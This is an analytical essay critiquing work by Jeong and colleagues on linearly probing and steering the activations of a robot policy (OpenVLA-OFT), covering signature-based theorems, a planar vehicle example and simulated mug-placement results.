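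The number of dimensions can be very large. If the series stops after level N, the proof bounds the error by C·qᴺ⁺¹ ÷ (1 − q), where C depends on the system and q is proportional to the length of the action and to the size of the largest control. Suppose C is 1, q is 0.5 and a robot has seven controls plus time. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 then requires N = 7, which means 2,396,745 coefficients for each quantity. By comparison, the layer that Jeong and colleagues later examined in a real policy has 229,376 numbers. The bound is a worst case, and many systems need far fewer coefficients. It holds only when q is below 1, so it covers only actions that are short enough or have small enough controls.

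A more serious restriction for robots is that the motion must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere. A mug's speed is zero as long as nothing touches it, so in an analytic model the mug could never move. The proof therefore does not cover ordinary grasping and pushing, or contact forces that appear only on touch. For a fixed starting state, a more general theorem covers any continuous function of the action, including one with a kink at contact. But as *How Fast Do Signatures Learn?* (2026) points out, that theorem does not specify how quickly the error falls as one adds terms.

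Even without these restrictions, proving that such an activation exists would be a weak result. Control theorists already knew that every system of this type has an equivalent description in infinitely many coordinates whose rates of change are linear when the controls are fixed, as *Efficient Optimal Path Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Koopman MPC* (2025) notes. The theorem concerns an activation that a mathematician could construct, and Jeong and colleagues do not assume that a trained policy has it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that if researchers testing which algorithm a network runs can use any encoding, they can match any algorithm to almost any network, sometimes even one with random weights. A claim about linear readout likewise needs limits, such as a particular trained network and a small number of dimensions.

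### A vehicle that drives and turns

The planar vehicle shows how the construction works. Its state consists of its forward position p_x, its sideways position p_y and its heading θ in radians, and its motion follows

dp_x/dt = v, dp_y/dt = θ·v and dθ/dt = ω.

At time t, the heading is the starting heading plus all the turning so far. Substituting this into the equation for sideways motion and adding up over the whole action gives

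p_y afterwards = p_y + θ·S¹ + S²¹.

The activation only needs to contain (p_y, θ, 1), and the weights for an action are (1, S¹, S²¹). Suppose the vehicle starts at p_y = 0.2 metres with a heading of 0.1 radians, then drives at 1 metre per second for one second while turning at 0.5 radians per second. Then S¹ is 1 and S²¹ is 0.25, so the vehicle ends at 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.55 metres. If it drives backwards instead, the weight on the heading, S¹, is negative.

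The series ends after three terms because the model uses θ in place of sin θ. The true sideways speed is v·sin θ, and its series never ends because differentiating a sine repeatedly keeps giving sines and cosines. The approximation is good when θ is near zero, but the sharpest turns in the simulation by Jeong and colleagues reach 1.1 radians (63 degrees), where it overstates the sideways speed by 23 percent.

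The true vehicle nevertheless has an exact probe of the same size. Kuan and Li (2025), in *EBIF*, showed that its motion becomes linear for any fixed controls if one adds cos θ, sin θ and a constant to the coordinates. If Δ(t) is the turn since the start, the angle-addition formula gives

p_y afterwards = p_y + sin θ · ∫ v·cos Δ dt + cos θ · ∫ v·sin Δ dt.

The two integrals depend only on the action, so an activation containing (p_y, sin θ, cos θ) is enough for a linear probe to predict each action's result exactly. In this code, the heading lies on a circle. If a network stored the heading along a straight line, no linear probe would be exact, because a weighted sum of p_y, θ and a constant cannot reproduce the sine. Linear prediction of every action's result can therefore be a reason for a curved code.

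Few systems are this convenient. A vehicle can shift sideways, a new kind of motion, by alternating short drives and turns, forwards and backwards. Combining this motion with driving and turning produces no others. *On Lie-Algebraic Conditions for Finite-Dimensional Koopman Bilinear Embeddings of Control-Affine Systems* (Katayama and Susuki, 2026) proves that a finite set of coordinates can describe the whole state and change linearly under fixed controls only if such combinations stop producing new motions. The paper's example suggests that this requirement is so strict that exact descriptions may be "nongeneric", or exceptional.

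### When an exact probe also steers

The second theorem of Jeong and colleagues links probing to steering, but only for a policy that chooses chunks at random with

probability of u ∝ μ(u) · exp(λ · S(u)),

where μ(u) is a baseline preference for each chunk and S(u) is its signature. This form resembles the last step of a language model. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied that step and called it a "type mismatch" to add a probe's weights to an activation, for the same reason that Yao and colleagues gave.

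In this policy, the activation multiplies the signature, so a steering vector needs one entry for each signature term. An exact probe provides such a vector. In the vehicle example, the vector is (p_y, θ, 1), whose entries multiply 1, S¹ and S²¹ in the formula for sideways position, so it changes with the vehicle's state. Adding α times this vector to the activation multiplies the probability of each chunk by exp(α·ψ), where ψ is the value of the probed quantity after that chunk, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

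Suppose the policy is equally likely to end 1 decimetre to the left (−1) or to the right (+1). With α = 1, the probabilities become 12 percent for left and 88 percent for right, so the average position is 0.76. With α = 2, the average is 0.96, and no value of α can raise it above 1. By the theorem, the average never falls as α increases, because its slope is the variance of the quantity across the policy's chunks, and a variance cannot be negative.

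Jeong and colleagues checked this on 671 possible chunks in which the vehicle turns one way and then back. The average sideways position rose from 0 at α = 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and eventually levelled off at 0.688, the highest value for any chunk. The slope matched the variance almost to rounding error. Since they built the probe and the policy to satisfy the theorem, this confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about trained networks.

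The theorem's result follows mostly from the form it assumes for the policy. Favouring chunks with a higher outcome raises the average outcome for any policy. The theorem assumes that adding a vector to a real policy's activation favours chunks in this way, which is the difficult part to establish. It also assumes an exact probe, and Jeong and colleagues leave open how much errors in the probe would worsen steering.

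### Two mugs in a simulator

Jeong and colleagues then tested a trained policy, OpenVLA-OFT. The original OpenVLA is slow to produce long action chunks because it outputs motor tokens one at a time. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, which produces a whole chunk in parallel. In the version they tested, a small network called the action head turns the last layer's activations into eight commands of seven numbers each. The action head has no randomness, so the second theorem does not apply to it.

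The test covered one simulated task, putting a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate. Jeong and colleagues ran the policy from 50 starting layouts. At each of 404 moments, they tried 32 action chunks, the policy's own and 31 variations on it, restoring the simulator to the same state before each one. The data are useful because they allow different actions to be compared from the same starting point.

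Their probe adds two parts. A static part with fixed weights estimates the current position, and an action-conditioned part estimates the change, using 32 principal components of the activation and the first two levels of the signature. The table gives the R² for each mug's height after the chunk, on episodes left out of the fit:

| Prediction | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
| Current height only | 0.64 | 0.62 |
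| Plus a change estimated without the action | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Plus the action, with the same effect in every state | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Plus the action, with an effect that depends on the state | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Change estimated by an unrestricted neural network | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the rise from 0.64 and 0.62 to 0.95 and 0.96, which Jeong and colleagues emphasize, comes from the second row, where the probe still has fixed weights and no information about the chunk. All 32 chunks are variations on the policy's own chunk, which the activation already determines. A probe can therefore predict that the mug is about to rise without information about which variation the arm will carry out. Taking the action into account removes about a third of the remaining error for the white mug and about half for the other.

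The action's role is clearer when the target is only the change in position. For one horizontal coordinate of the yellow-and-white mug, R² was 0.66 without the action, 0.80 when the action had the same effect in every state, and 0.90 when its effect depended on the state. The state matters because a mug moves with the hand only when the gripper holds or pushes it. For the hand, state-dependent effects made no difference, as expected, because the commands move it directly. An unrestricted network improved R² for the mugs' changes by at most about 0.03, so in this task the product of activation and signature captures nearly all the predictable effect.

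Jeong and colleagues' probe results don't establish their conclusion that the policy's activations encode what an action will do to the objects. In their vehicle example, the activation contains only the current position, the current heading and a constant, while the probe's weights supply the laws of motion. The policy's activations could likewise encode only where the mugs are and whether the gripper holds one, and the probe could have learned the consequences of actions from about 13,000 simulated chunks.

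### Steering through the action head

OpenVLA-OFT's activations and the signature have different coordinates, so the vector from the theorem cannot be added to the activation. Jeong and colleagues used the chain rule instead:

1. Use the probe to calculate how the quantity depends on each signature term in the current state.
2. Nudge the activation along each of the 32 principal components, run the action head again, and record how the signature of its chunk changes.
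3. Combine the two results to find the direction in which the predicted quantity rises fastest.
4. Add multiples of this direction to the activation, run the head, and carry out the new chunk in the simulator from the same physical state.

They compared this with the weights of the action-conditioned probe, the weights of the static probe, and the simulator gradient, which is the best local direction according to the simulator itself. The table gives the median difference in millimetres between the strongest positive and the strongest negative edit. For distances, a positive number means getting closer:

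| Quantity | Simulator gradient | Through the head | Action-conditioned weights | Static weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of hand | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| Height of white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Height of yellow-and-white mug | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| White mug to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Hand to white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
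| Hand to yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The direction through the head matched the simulator gradient almost perfectly, while the static probe's direction lowered all three heights and moved the white mug away from its plate. Jeong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the policy may compensate for what it perceives. Suppose a policy lifts a mug towards a height of 20 cm and covers half the remaining distance in each chunk. From 10 cm, it lifts the mug by 5 cm, to 15 cm. If an engineer edits the activation to encode a height of 12 cm, the policy lifts the mug by only 4 cm, from 10 cm to 14 cm, so raising the encoded height lowers the real one. The chain rule avoids this mistake because it includes the head's response.

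### What the monotone range adds

If a quantity changes smoothly with the activation and its gradient is not zero, a small enough edit in some direction must raise it. A local steering direction is therefore expected, but Jeong and colleagues also found that the direction keeps working over a measurable range. They tried seven strengths, up to 4 percent of the activation's length either way. Steering through the head raised the quantity monotonically in 138 of 140 cases (20 states for each of seven quantities). They counted a case as monotonic if the rank correlation between strength and outcome was at least 0.8, which allows an occasional step in the wrong direction.

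Random directions met the same criterion in 40 to 52 percent of cases, depending on the quantity. Reversing a random direction gives another random direction, so about as many should have lowered the quantity just as steadily. At least four in five directions therefore seem to produce a steady change over this range, which means the response is close to a straight line in most directions. The chosen direction stands out for the size of its effect, about a centimetre from one extreme to the other in a chunk lasting 0.4 seconds. The probe also predicted that size fairly well, with measured slopes typically 1.01 to 1.26 times the predicted ones.

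For the 140 cases, Jeong and colleagues chose the states where the quantity varied most among the candidate chunks, rather than sampling states at random. For mug heights and distances to the plates, they also required the mug to respond to at least half of the chunks. In many of these states the gripper was probably already holding the mug, so raising the mug amounted to raising the hand.

They also steered in a closed loop, recalculating the direction before each of six chunks, with edits up to twice as strong. After 2.4 seconds, the hand was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm with steering towards it and 20 cm with steering away. For the yellow-and-white mug, the distances were 26.9, 24.1 and 29.8 cm. Steering shifted the hand's path by several centimetres, but in every run the hand still headed for the white mug, the first one in the task. These distances come from a single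 episode, too little to show how reliable the method is or whether the robot would still complete the task.

### How much of the hypothesis is left

Under the original hypothesis, a concept has one direction for all inputs. Jeong and colleagues keep a narrower version, in which the same weights predict the outcome of a given action in every state. This could have proved false in OpenVLA-OFT, and it held up well on one task with only 32 components and two levels of the signature. However, the weights are a non-linear function of the action, and the steering vector is a gradient that has to be recalculated in every state.

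Changing the distance from the hand to a mug, like changing speed, requires a vector that depends on the state even if the code is linear, because the mug can be on either side of the hand. But steering with a new vector in every state can also work when the code is curved. If a joint angle is represented on a circle, for example, the gradient gives the right direction at each angle. Successful steering of this kind therefore doesn't show whether the code is a line or a curve. Manifold steering addresses this problem by fitting the curve itself.

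Jeong and colleagues could test the original version with the data they already have. They could average the steering directions for hand height over half of the episodes, then add that one vector in every state of the other half. The only fixed vectors they tried, apart from random ones, were the static probe's weights, which are a poor choice because they don't account for the action head. If the averaged vector worked nearly as well as the recalculated ones, hand height would have a single steering direction in this policy, at least over the range tested.
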